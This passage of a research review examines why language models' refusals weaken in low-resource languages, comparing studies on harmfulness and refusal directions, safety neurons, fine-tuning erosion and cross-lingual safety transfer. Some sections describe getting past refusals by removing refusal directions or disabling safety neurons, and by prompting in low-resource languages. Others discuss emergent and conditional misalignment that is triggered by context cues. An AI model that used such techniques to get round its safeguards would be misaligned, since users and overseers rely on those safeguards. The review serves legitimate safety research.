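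However, the harmful and harmless prompts may be easier to separate than they seem. The harmful ones come from safety tests and the harmless ones from a general set of instructions, so the two groups also differ in subject matter. A model that recognized only a few alarming words in a Khmer sentence might still score that sentence higher than a request for a recipe. Harmless prompts that contain the same alarming words would make a harder test.

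### Adding the missing signal

If a low score causes the failure, raising the score should bring refusals back. Aziz and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to the activations in increasing amounts. In Qwen2.5-7B, this restored many refusals in low-resource languages, but those languages needed a larger amount than high-resource languages to reach the highest refusal rate.

This shows that the later steps, from signal to refusal, can work in those languages. It is weaker evidence about whether the model had recognized the harm, since adding such a direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests. The researchers therefore built a classifier that uses a prompt's activations to determine whether to add or remove the direction. They trained it on high-resource languages and used ten directions instead of one.

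It still needed a threshold, and thresholds from high-resource languages often fitted poorly. In a simpler test with the single direction, one or two harmful and harmless examples in the target language often improved the classification. Computing a new direction from the same examples usually worked worse. The direction from high-resource languages therefore carried over, but the threshold between harmful and harmless prompts had shifted.

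The next table shows the effect on the six low-resource languages. Selectivity is the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points. The last two columns split the harmful prompts that the models still didn't refuse into two groups, each shown as a percentage of all harmful prompts.

| Model | Selectivity before | Threshold from high-resource languages | With 32 target-language examples of each kind | Classifier missed the harm | Direction added, still no refusal |
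|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 | 12.0 | 25.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 | 25.9 | 26.2 |

With the target-language examples, the average refusal rate for harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while the rate for harmless prompts rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. Scores on a translated general exam barely changed. The models' weights stayed the same, so whatever information the classifier used was already in the activations.

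But the classifier was added to the model, and information that a classifier can extract isn't necessarily information the model uses. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Qwen2.5-7B itself had recognized a harmful request in Khmer. The paper's title is stronger than its conclusion, which is that a complete absence of harmfulness information can't explain many of the failures.

The remaining failures differ between models. Nearly all of Gemma's occurred on prompts that the classifier missed. In Qwen, two-thirds occurred even though the classifier had detected the harm and added the direction. In Amharic, the most extreme case, the classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful prompts but Qwen refused only 32.2%. This may be because Qwen can't write a coherent refusal in Amharic, in which case better access to a shared store wouldn't be enough.

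The method also worked on prompts that native speakers had written or edited. On a safety test in five varieties of Indonesian and related languages, including Javanese and Sundanese, refusal rates rose from 6–16% to 60–89%, depending on the model. Machine translation therefore can't account for the whole effect.

Another attempt to add a refusal signal had mixed results. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* reports that a direction computed from English prompts restored refusals in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa. But on Llama-3-8B, the main version of the method also made the model refuse every harmless prompt. In Arabic, the method failed on all four models at every strength. This is hard to explain under the access view, because Arabic has far more training text than Igala. The study also reports that Qwen2.5-7B originally refused 11% of the time in Arabic,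 while Aziz and colleagues measured 82.5% for the same model. The two studies must have used very different prompts or scoring, so the failure in Arabic needs an independent check.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

The access view requires that a model can represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence of this in work that wasn't about differences between languages. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting markers after the instruction. At the first point, the activations reflected the harm, since those for harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for harmful requests that it refused. At the second, they reflected the coming answer, since those for the harmful requests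 it answered resembled those for harmless requests it answered.

The directions Zhao and colleagues found at these two points were nearly unrelated in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. To tell them apart, the researchers added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the normal reply to a harmless request from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally did not.

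The first of these results is more convincing. The refusal direction may simply push a model toward negative words such as "No", so the second result could hide a change in the model's judgment. A reader commenting on a post about *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* pointed out that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by prompting words that express refusal.

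Later work supports the separation between detecting harm and refusing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *LLM-VA* that models represent the decision to answer and the judgment that a request is safe as nearly perpendicular directions. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method intended to link harmfulness and refusal, so that a model that detects harm is more likely to refuse.

The distinction between judging harm and refusing also complicates the results in low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues read activations at the final token, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mainly reflect whether the model will refuse. The harmfulness score that Aziz and colleagues report may therefore partly measure how inclined the model is to refuse. If so, a low score in Amharic would reflect the weak refusal rather than independently explain it. Reading the activations at the end of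 the instruction in each language would show whether the model's judgment of harm also weakens.

### The rival explanation: poor understanding

A simpler explanation is that models understand low-resource languages too poorly to recognize harm. Wang and colleagues leaned toward this explanation, suggesting that weaker understanding makes the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts overlap. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), a study of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, provides some of the strongest evidence against a well-formed shared representation of harm.

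For each language $L$, they computed the difference $r_L$ between harmful and harmless prompts by the usual subtraction of averages, then calculated how much of the English difference it retained:

$$\text{Retained}_L = 100 \times \frac{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_L}{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{English}}}$$

A value of 100 means that moving from harmless to harmful prompts shifts the activations as far along the English direction as it does in English. Zero means no shift along that direction, and a negative value means a shift the opposite way. These are the percentages for literal translations:

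| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.7 | −0.6 | 2.1 | −7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8 | −1.6 | −7.4 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 1.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%. Native speakers also rewrote the prompts with local idioms and settings, and these versions gave similar results.

This appears to contradict the high AUC values, but the two studies differ in most respects other than the two models and two low-resource languages they share.

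| | Aziz and colleagues | Oppong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba | Twi, Hausa, Amharic, Swahili |
| Harmful prompts | Machine translations | Translations corrected by native speakers, plus local rewrites |
| Harmless prompts | Translations of the same English instructions | Texts from other datasets, not matched across languages |
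| Source of the direction | Ten high-resource languages | English |
| Main measure | Whether harmful prompts score higher | How much of the English difference remains |

Part of the disagreement comes from using different measures. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts are 10 units apart along the English direction in English but only 1 unit apart in Amharic, so Amharic retains 10% of the separation. If the scores in each Amharic group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUC is still 0.92. A weak signal can be easy to detect if it is consistent, as the access view would predict.

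The negative values are harder to reconcile. In Llama, harmful Amharic prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones, which would normally put the AUC below 0.5, but Aziz and colleagues found AUCs far above 0.5 in every language. They used a different layer and a direction drawn from more languages, which may explain some of the conflict, but the most likely cause is the choice of harmless prompts. Oppong and colleagues took their harmless Twi text from a collection of parallel sentences, and their harmless Amharic, Hausa and Swahili text from instruction datasets. Their harmful and harmless prompts therefore differ in style and subject as well as harm, and these differences vary by language.

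Testing a control language could have shown how much this matters. Oppong and colleagues say that no suitable moderately resourced language exists for models of this size, because developers haven't explicitly trained such models to be safe in one. But Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B refused 87% and 81% of harmful requests in German. If German had also retained less than 10% in Oppong and colleagues' study, the measure would have been at fault.

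Oppong and colleagues' interpretation is closer to the access view than to the rival explanation. They suggest that models encode the concepts but don't route them to refusal. Their main reason is that literal and local versions of the harmful prompts had very similar activations, with cosine similarities of at least 0.95. This is weak support, because they subtracted the same harmless average from both versions, and two paraphrases in one language are likely to look alike even to a model that understands neither well. They also say that Mistral clearly understood a harmful Swahili request that it agreed to, but the note beside the example describes its understanding as limited.

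The models' answers support the rival explanation more directly. Native speakers reported that the models understood Twi and Amharic poorly and constantly repeated themselves, and that Qwen severely corrupted the Amharic script. Qwen misidentified one Twi request as Wolof, another West African language, and replied in French. The corrupted Amharic may also explain why Qwen so often failed to refuse in that language even after Aziz and colleagues added the harmfulness direction.

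Oppong and colleagues also estimated that the models would begin a standard refusal only about 1% of the time. This probably greatly underestimates how often the models would refuse in any wording. For Swahili, their estimate averaged about 0.2% across the models, whereas Aziz and colleagues, using a judge, found refusal rates of 23% in Qwen and 39% in Llama. Different prompts may explain part of the gap, but Oppong and colleagues' short list of set phrases also probably misses most ways of declining.

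*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* provides separate evidence of poor understanding, in models working with retrieved web pages. Four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 99.2% of the goals in English but only 10.0% to 48.4% across four lower-resource languages. Other groups of models recovered 60.1% to 94.7%. The models Aziz and colleagues tested fall within the smaller size range, so poor understanding is a serious possibility for them too.

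The two explanations may describe different degrees of the same problem. A model that half understands a request could detect some harm in it and give it a low harmfulness score. Calling this poor access or weak representation is then mostly a choice of words. The distinction matters when a model shows that it understands a request, for example by summarizing it correctly, and still doesn't refuse. The most direct way to settle the question would be to compare comprehension and harmfulness scores for each prompt.

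### Which languages should lose their refusals first?

If low-resource requests have small margins, they should need the least damage from fine-tuning to fall below the level for refusal. Their refusal rate won't necessarily drop by the most percentage points when all languages are damaged equally. On the logistic curve, starting from Aziz and colleagues' average refusal rates, losing one unit of margin in every language would lower refusal by about 15 points in high-resource languages and about 21 in each of the other two groups. Losing two units would lower it by 38 points in high-resource languages, 45 in medium-resource languages and only 34 in low-resource languages.

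Aziz and colleagues didn't test any fine-tuned models. They also measured scores without estimating the level at which each model refuses, so they didn't measure margins in full. Their results make the prediction plausible but don't test it.

When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the models' internal signal of harmfulness hardly changed. If that also holds in low-resource languages, such training mainly damages the link between detecting harm and refusing. The access view holds that this link is already weak in those languages.

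The closest data on harmless fine-tuning come from Hawkins and colleagues, who didn't measure margins in each language. Compliance before fine-tuning is a poor substitute, because it also depends on how well the models write each language. Taken at face value, it would imply larger margins in Portuguese and Hindi than in English. If fine-tuning then reduced the margin equally in all languages, English compliance should stay higher than compliance in the training language. It did in 11 of the 12 comparisons available for the three smallest models, with the exception of Gemma-3-1B after the gentler Portuguese run. This is only weak support, because English compliance would also stay higher after any change too small to close the original gap. The study's two significant correlations with resource level are also in the opposite direction to the simple prediction.

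Harmful fine-tuning provides a clearer counterexample. When Poppi and colleagues trained Qwen-2 on harmful English data, Bengali went from the highest compliance rate of the five languages to the lowest. Bengali refusals may still have failed first, with the model's declining skill in Bengali holding down the final rate. But the study reports rates only before and after training, so it can't show the order in which the languages failed.

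No study seems to have measured both each language's margin before fine-tuning and its losses afterward. Such a study would need to test the model repeatedly during training and count unusable answers separately from refusals. If models repeatedly stopped refusing first in languages with large margins, while still understanding and writing those languages well, differences in margin couldn't explain the uneven loss. Fine-tuning would have to be damaging some languages' access to the shared store more than others', or damaging something specific to particular languages.

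## The view that alignment is partly tied to particular languages

The language-bound view can be true without a model having a full copy of its values for every language, as long as some of what makes it refuse works in one language and not in others. Safety training in English could produce this by tying refusal partly to English cues, since only the part tied to meaning would carry over to other languages. If developers later added preference pairs in Hindi, some of the resulting refusals could depend on Hindi in the same way. Harmless fine-tuning could then weaken one of these parts without affecting the others, which would help explain the opposite movements in Gemma-3-4B.

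### Refusal directions in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

The finding that one refusal direction works in 14 languages provides little evidence about languages with very little data, because Yoruba was the only clear example of such a language and was also the main exception. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages: Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian written in Cyrillic). On the 0-to-5 scale of available data, Belarusian scores 3, Yoruba 2, and Bashkir and Tajik 1.

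Before any intervention, the model failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. These rates include nonsensical answers.

When a model already complies with 92% of requests, removing a refusal direction can't raise the rate much. Ivanova therefore divides the change by the room that was left:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

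For example, removing the English direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 87.9% to 97.7%. This is an increase of 9.8 points out of a possible 12.1, so $\Delta = 0.098 / 0.121 = 0.81$. A value of 1 means that the model stopped refusing entirely, and a negative value means that it refused more than before. The table gives compliance rates in percent, with $\Delta$ in parentheses.

| Direction removed | Test in English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
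|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 (1.0) | 99.8 (1.0) | 97.7 (0.8) | 99.1 (0.9) |
| Belarusian | 93.2 (0.9) | 95.5 (0.9) | 89.5 (0.1) | 96.5 (0.6) |
| Bashkir | 5.9 (0.0) | 43.9 (0.3) | 72.2 (−1.3) | 84.6 (−0.9) |
| Tajik | 33.2 (0.3) | 71.9 (0.6) | 88.6 (0.1) | 92.0 (0.0) |

The English refusal direction removes refusals in every language tested. The Belarusian direction does too, except in Bashkir, where its effect is within the margin of error. The Bashkir and Tajik directions do not remove refusals even in their own languages. Ivanova concludes that refusal directions are universal to varying degrees, depending on how well the model is aligned in the language each direction comes from.

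The values of $\Delta$ for Bashkir and Tajik are less precise than they look. Tajik has only 8 points of room, so an error of one point in the compliance rate changes $\Delta$ by about 0.12. $\Delta$ is also lopsided, since it can't exceed 1 but can fall far below −1. The −1.3 in Bashkir represents a drop of 16 points.

### Separate stores or no usable signal?

Removing the Bashkir direction more than doubled refusals in Bashkir, from 12.1% to 27.8%, and reduced them in Belarusian. If Bashkir had its own store of refusals, removing the direction should have reduced refusals in Bashkir, even if it did nothing elsewhere. Removing the Tajik direction had no net effect in Tajik but nearly tripled compliance in Belarusian and raised it from 4.9% to 33.2% in English. Ivanova says that neither direction reliably changes refusals in any of the languages, which understates the Tajik result. However,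 the study doesn't check whether removing the directions damaged the model in other ways, so some of the increase in compliance could be garbled text.

The few refusals the model produces in Bashkir and Tajik depend heavily on the English direction. Removing it cut refusals from 12.1% to 2.3% in Bashkir and from 8.0% to 0.9% in Tajik. If the model stored refusal separately for Bashkir, removing the English direction should have left it intact.

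Alternatively, the model may have no usable refusal signal in these languages. Ivanova used the silhouette score to measure how well the activations separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. A score of 1 means the two groups are perfectly separate, and 0 means they overlap. The score was 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir. The method may also have produced the weak directions. If Ivanova followed Wang and colleagues in dropping harmful prompts that the model wasn't inclined to refuse, few Bashkir prompts can have remained. If those prompts were kept, the average came mostly from requests that the model went on to answer. In both cases, the resulting direction would be a poor estimate of what happens when the model refuses in Bashkir.

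Two results suggest that some signal exists. First, adding the English direction lowered compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, so the model can refuse in both languages when pushed strongly enough. Ivanova doesn't report whether it also began refusing harmless requests. Second, the Bashkir and Tajik directions resemble the English one at other layers than the one Ivanova used. She took all the directions from layer 30, where the Bashkir direction is unrelated to the English one. The Bashkir direction is most similar to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at around layers 20 to 25.

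Aziz and colleagues also found that harmful prompts were easy to tell from harmless ones in most of their 23 languages. They used the dataset's own labels, so the result didn't depend on whether the model refused. Low silhouette scores don't contradict this result, because the score uses every dimension of the activations, and two groups can overlap in most dimensions but differ clearly along one. However, Aziz and colleagues didn't test Bashkir or Tajik.

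Ivanova's results therefore fit the access view better than separate storage. A defender of the language-bound view could still argue that refusal is tied to the languages that safety training reached, and that Bashkir isn't one of them. That would mean Bashkir lacks stored values rather than having its own separate set. The evidence comes from a single model and from machine translations, which Ivanova checked using Russian, Turkish and Persian, with the least confidence in the Bashkir ones. A useful next step would be to take the Bashkir direction from layers 35 to 40 and test whether removing it stops refusals in Bashkir.

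### Neurons that differ between languages

A study of individual neurons gives better evidence for the language-bound view. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* identifies safety neurons separately for ten languages in a Qwen model that handles both text and images. For each language, the researchers took the 3% of feed-forward neurons in each layer that contributed most on harmful inputs, then dropped those that also ranked high on harmless ones. French, Spanish and German shared about 55% to 60% of their safety neurons, but Chinese shared only about 30% to 40% with the European languages. The model also complied with harmful requests less often in languages with more safety neurons, with a correlation of −0.81 when the harm was mainly in the image and −0.70 when it was mainly in the text.

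Disabling the safety neurons raised average compliance with text-based harmful requests from 19.6% to 58.4%. The model scored 69.2 on a multilingual math test with these neurons disabled, the same as with random neurons disabled and slightly above its original 67.7. Broad damage is therefore unlikely to explain the rise in compliance, at least in this model. The text-only neuron studies did not include such a check.

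A defender of the shared view would point out that even Chinese shares far more than chance would produce, since two random sets of 3% would overlap by only about 3%. The study also found that English and Chinese have more safety neurons than the other languages, mainly in layers 25 to 35, and attributes the difference to the amount of data. But it counts only English and Chinese as high-resource, which puts French, German and Japanese in the low-resource group.

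More importantly, the researchers didn't disable the neurons specific to one language on their own. Zhang, Xie and colleagues suggest that in text models such neurons handle surface features of the language, while the core of refusal relies on neurons shared with English, but they didn't test this separately either.

The strongest apparent evidence for the shared view is that safety neurons found in German also work as training targets for French and Spanish. This result is little evidence of where the model stores its refusals, because training random neurons worked nearly as well as training safety neurons in the vision-language study. Training random neurons lowered compliance with image-based requests from 30.7% to 7.7%, compared with 6.2% for safety neurons.

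Overlap also doesn't prove that two languages share content. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes a small model that learned two languages with no vocabulary in common. When it trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, the answers in both languages occupied nearly the same region of activation space, but the same number had unrelated representations in the two languages (cosine similarity 0.015). Two languages could likewise use many of the same safety neurons for different content. This objection doesn't apply to the refusal directions of well-aligned languages, because removing the German direction ended refusals in other languages.

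### Safety signals in several layers

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, looked for differences between whole layers. They strengthened and then weakened one layer at a time and counted the safe answers to 2,000 harmful requests in each of 18 languages. A layer's sensitivity in a language is the difference between the two counts:

$$S = |C_{\text{stronger}} - C_{\text{weaker}}|$$

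In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 was sensitive in many languages. Japanese and Korean had additional peaks at layers 12 to 14, and Dutch at layers 18, 19 and 29.

The formula can miss important layers. If a model normally gives 1,600 safe answers and either change reduces this to 1,300, the sensitivity is zero even though the layer matters. And because nonsense may count as safe, a peak for Dutch could partly reflect the model's need for that layer to write Dutch.

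Many of the supposedly language-specific layers serve several languages. For Qwen3-8B, the researchers list two such layers for each of 17 languages, or 34 choices in all. Only five of those choices are layers listed for just one language, whereas random choices would give about 13. Layer 24, for example, is listed for German, Hindi, Japanese, Dutch, Polish and Swedish. Different languages may use different neurons within the same layer, but the list suggests overlapping groups of languages more than a separate store for each language.

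Li, Song and colleagues then used the layers to filter out fine-tuning examples likely to weaken safety. In the two Qwen models, combining shared and language-specific layers reduced harmful answers to 46.5% and 41.1% of the number after random filtering, compared with 56.4% and 51.9% for an older method that uses one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods tied at about 32%, and the shared layer alone was competitive in several tests. The extra layers thus carry useful information in some models, although using more layers might help even if none were specific to a language.

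In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) found a closer connection between safety and language. They broke activations into components, called features, and selected the ones that best predicted a harmful answer, a safe answer or the language of the prompt. In the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the safety features pointed in similar directions to the language features. Changing the safety features sometimes also changed the language of the answer, in the extreme case completely. In Gemma-2-9B, the two kinds of features remained largely separate.

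The shared view can plausibly explain a late feature that predicts safe answers in Russian. Late layers turn a result into words of a particular language, so the feature may represent a refusal that the model is about to write in Russian, after a decision that doesn't depend on the language. Upadhyaya and Sikdar also found that languages share safety features most in the middle layers, as this explanation would predict. But the safety signals were strongest in the late layers, and in Qwen and Gemma they never peaked in the middle.

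The two studies also differ on Llama-3.1-8B. In one, layer 8 is the most sensitive when researchers strengthen and weaken layers. In the other, features that early in the model predict almost nothing about whether the answer is safe. Changing an early layer may affect everything after it, so the location of a "safety layer" depends partly on the method.

### How a second language changes English concepts

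Languages might also affect values through the concepts that a model learns during pretraining. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models that differed in controlled ways. Some learned only English, while others learned English and one of eight other languages. They used 3,000 common English words to line up the activations of each pair of models, then compared where 1,000 other English concepts fell on 50 scales, such as from white to red. A model that had also learned another language might place "wedding dress" closer to red than an English-only model would.

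The bilingual models differed more from the English-only models than English-only models with different random seeds differed from one another. This held even when both models had seen the same amount of English, from entirely different documents. On average, the differences were largest in the middle layers, where languages supposedly share meaning. If the meanings of "dangerous" or "illegal" can shift in the same way, what a model counts as harmful may depend on the languages it learned.

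However, the concepts whose representations shifted were English ones. Training on Chinese or Persian can change how a model represents English only if the languages share parameters, so the result is evidence against a separate store for each language. It is consistent with a shared store whose content depends on the mix of languages. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test refusals or any other behavior, and they used only one random seed for each bilingual condition.

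### Language as a context

The most promising argument for the language-bound view comes from research on conditional learning. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in many unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that this behavior can be rare or absent until a prompt shares features with the training data. After fine-tuning on a mixture of safe recipes and fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. After fine-tuning on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under standard testing, but 25% of the time when the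 prompt asked for answers in a code format.

The cues in these experiments were topics, formats and instructions, never the language of the prompt. Still, language is an obvious candidate, because every example in a Portuguese dataset is in Portuguese. Suppose that fine-tuning changes the margin for refusal in two ways, with a general change $g$ in every context and a conditional change $k$ that depends on how closely the context resembles the training data:

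$$\Delta m_L = g + k\,s_L$$

Here $s_L$ runs from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (full resemblance). If Portuguese training makes the model slightly more cautious in general ($g = 0.5$) but more willing to answer in contexts like the training data ($k = -2$), the margin falls by 1.5 in Portuguese, where $s_L = 1$, and rises by 0.3 in English, where $s_L$ might be 0.1. These invented numbers reproduce the pattern in Gemma-3-4B.

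All of this is compatible with the shared view, because in the example only the new willingness to answer depends on Portuguese. The original refusals could still come from one shared store, in which case conditional learning would show that the damage is tied to a language but not that the values were. The language-bound view is fully supported only if the original safety training was also conditional, so that refusals depend partly on English or the other languages in the safety data.

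A conditional behavior doesn't necessarily need its own components either. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines models that had learned to switch to another language when a trigger phrase appeared. Some of the attention heads (separate units within a model's attention layers) that responded to the trigger also normally control the output language. Of all the heads in either group, 18% to 43% were in both. In these models, though, the change of language was the response to the trigger, not the trigger itself.

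Resemblance to the training data is also a matter of degree. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that models misbehaved more on prompts whose activations, before fine-tuning, were closer to those of the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and misbehavior was −0.73. If languages work the same way, training in Portuguese should affect behavior in Spanish more than in Chinese, without any sharp boundary between where each language's values are stored.

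*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry between tasks. Misalignment was usually strongest on the task that had caused it, but retraining on other tasks mostly brought it close to zero. This suggests that undoing conditional misalignment doesn't always require matching the original data. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that a little misalignment (0.41%) remained under the coding prompt after 10,000 benign examples. Neither study compared languages.

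Existing data on harmful fine-tuning suggest that language is a weak cue. After Poppi and colleagues trained Qwen-2 on harmful English examples, the model complied with harmful requests almost as often in Chinese as in English. But every training example contained a harmful request, a cue that appears in every language. Language may matter more when the examples are harmless and lack that cue.

Hawkins and colleagues' experiment with harmless data comes closest to a direct test, because the training sets and test questions were translations of one another. If language acts as a cue, compliance should rise more in the training language than in English. In the gentler runs with Portuguese and Hindi, compliance rose by more percentage points in the training language in three of the four comparisons for Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B. In the main runs, this happened in only one comparison, by less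 than a point. One possible reason is that fine-tuning first changes behavior in the training language, and the change then spreads to other languages. Dubiński and colleagues saw something similar when they increased the share of poisonous recipes and misalignment began to appear in answers to questions unrelated to fish. Hawkins and colleagues' results only hint that language acts as a cue, because there were only four comparisons and fluency changed at the same time.

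## Does safety training in one language reach the others?

Erosion experiments weaken refusals through training in one language and check which other languages lose them. Researchers can also teach a model to refuse in one language and measure refusals in the others. If all languages share one store of alignment, refusals learned from English examples should appear in Slovenian too. They should be weaker there if Slovenian has poor access to that store, and mostly absent if alignment is language-bound.

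This test has a weakness similar to a problem with erosion. Training only on refusals can make a model more likely to refuse requests in general, which would lower compliance in every language even if the model stored its values separately for each. Results on harmless requests therefore matter as much as results on harmful ones.

### Two results from 2024

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) seemed to show in *The Language Barrier* that safety training transfers badly. They took Llama-2-7B before any safety training and fine-tuned it on safety data translated into ten languages. Five were high-resource languages, with plenty of training text (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French), and five were low-resource languages, with little (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh Mongolian). Excluding irrelevant answers, compliance fell from 77.4% to 57.4% in the high-resource languages, but only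 from 80.4% to 70.6% in the low-resource ones. Adding RLHF raised the rates again, to 66.0% and 78.0%.

These figures don't measure transfer because the training data covered all ten languages. Supervised fine-tuning in one language at a time tested transfer more directly. Training in a high-resource language lowered compliance only in high-resource languages, and training in a low-resource language didn't lower it in any language, including the one used for training.

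If training on Hausa examples doesn't teach a model to refuse in Hausa, the result can't show where the model would have stored that behavior. Shen and colleagues suspected that the model had seen too little text in low-resource languages like Hausa during pretraining. Consistent with this, the scoring model they trained for RLHF picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% of the time, about chance, in low-resource ones. But a version of Llama-2 with extra multilingual pretraining did only 2.4 points better in each group. The compliance rates are also weak evidence, because even after fine-tuning only 38% of answers in high-resource languages and 28% in low-resource ones were relevant to the request.

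Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, found good transfer for a different behavior, writing toxic text. They used DPO to train six models on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same prompt. They then gave the models prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, in 17 languages, and sampled 25 short continuations of each. In mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. In Llama-3-8B it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%.

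The two results conflict less than they seem to. The tool that scored toxicity covers only languages with at least a moderate amount of text, so Li and colleagues did not test languages with as little text as Kamba or Igbo. Shen and colleagues also found some transfer among high-resource languages. The tasks differ too, since a model can avoid toxic text by steering away from certain words, but to refuse a request it has to recognize what the request is for. Training also made the continuations less fluent, which may have lowered the toxicity scores slightly because garbled text counts as non-toxic.

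### Neurons for toxic text in many languages

Li and colleagues also looked for the reason English training worked elsewhere. They examined mGPT's feed-forward parts, also called MLP layers. The output of such a layer is a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j\, v_j, \qquad a_j = g(k_j \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations entering the layer. The key vector $k_j$ detects a pattern in $x$, and the function $g$ lets strong matches through and mostly blocks the rest. The value vector $v_j$ makes certain words more likely. If a prompt gives neuron $j$ an activation $a_j$ of 3, the layer adds three times $v_j$ to its output. Training that reduces the activation to 0 removes this contribution for every prompt that used to trigger the neuron, regardless of the prompt's language.

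To find the neurons behind toxic text, the researchers trained a classifier on English comments and picked the 100 value vectors most similar to the direction it had learned. Thirty-six of mGPT's 196,608 neurons had one of these vectors and were active when the model continued the toxic English prompts. Several of the vectors each promoted words with related meanings in many languages. Prompts in other languages activated the same neurons, and after English DPO the activations fell in all 17 languages. When the researchers lowered the 36 activations directly, without any training, average toxicity across the languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1.

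This is good evidence that one small set of neurons affects how toxic the model's text is in many languages. However, the search started from English, so it couldn't have found neurons that matter only in Korean. Korean was one of the languages that improved least, along with Hindi, Arabic and Czech.

Transfer was strongest in languages where the model represented sentences and their English translations similarly. Li and colleagues used mGPT's activations to match 200 prompts with their English translations. Across languages, the accuracy of this matching correlated at 0.73 with the percentage drop in toxicity. But the four languages with the weakest transfer also had the fewest training tokens, and those with the strongest were Romance and Germanic languages, which resemble English in script and vocabulary. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether the transfer came from shared representation,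 similarity to English, or the amount of training data.

### Retraining models without refusals

The most direct test of refusals is *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, published in July 2026. It introduces RefusEU, a dataset of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each with a refusal as the preferred answer. The researchers took Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, after other developers had removed the refusal direction, and retrained them by DPO on different selections of languages. They then tested the models on 1,400 harmful requests per language. The table gives compliance rates in percent.

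| 70B model, by test language | Original | Refusal removed | Trained on English | On six high-resource languages | On all but English | On all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.3 | 81.1 | <0.1 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Spanish | 1.0 | 76.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Italian | 2.3 | 66.7 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Polish | 3.3 | 88.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| Slovak | 2.4 | 72.1 | 13.5 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
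| Slovenian | 7.4 | 73.3 | 19.8 | 11.1 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lithuanian | 4.9 | 50.4 | 8.2 | 5.9 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Average of 12 | 3.0 | 67.9 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| **8B model, average of 12** | 10.3 | 59.4 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 |

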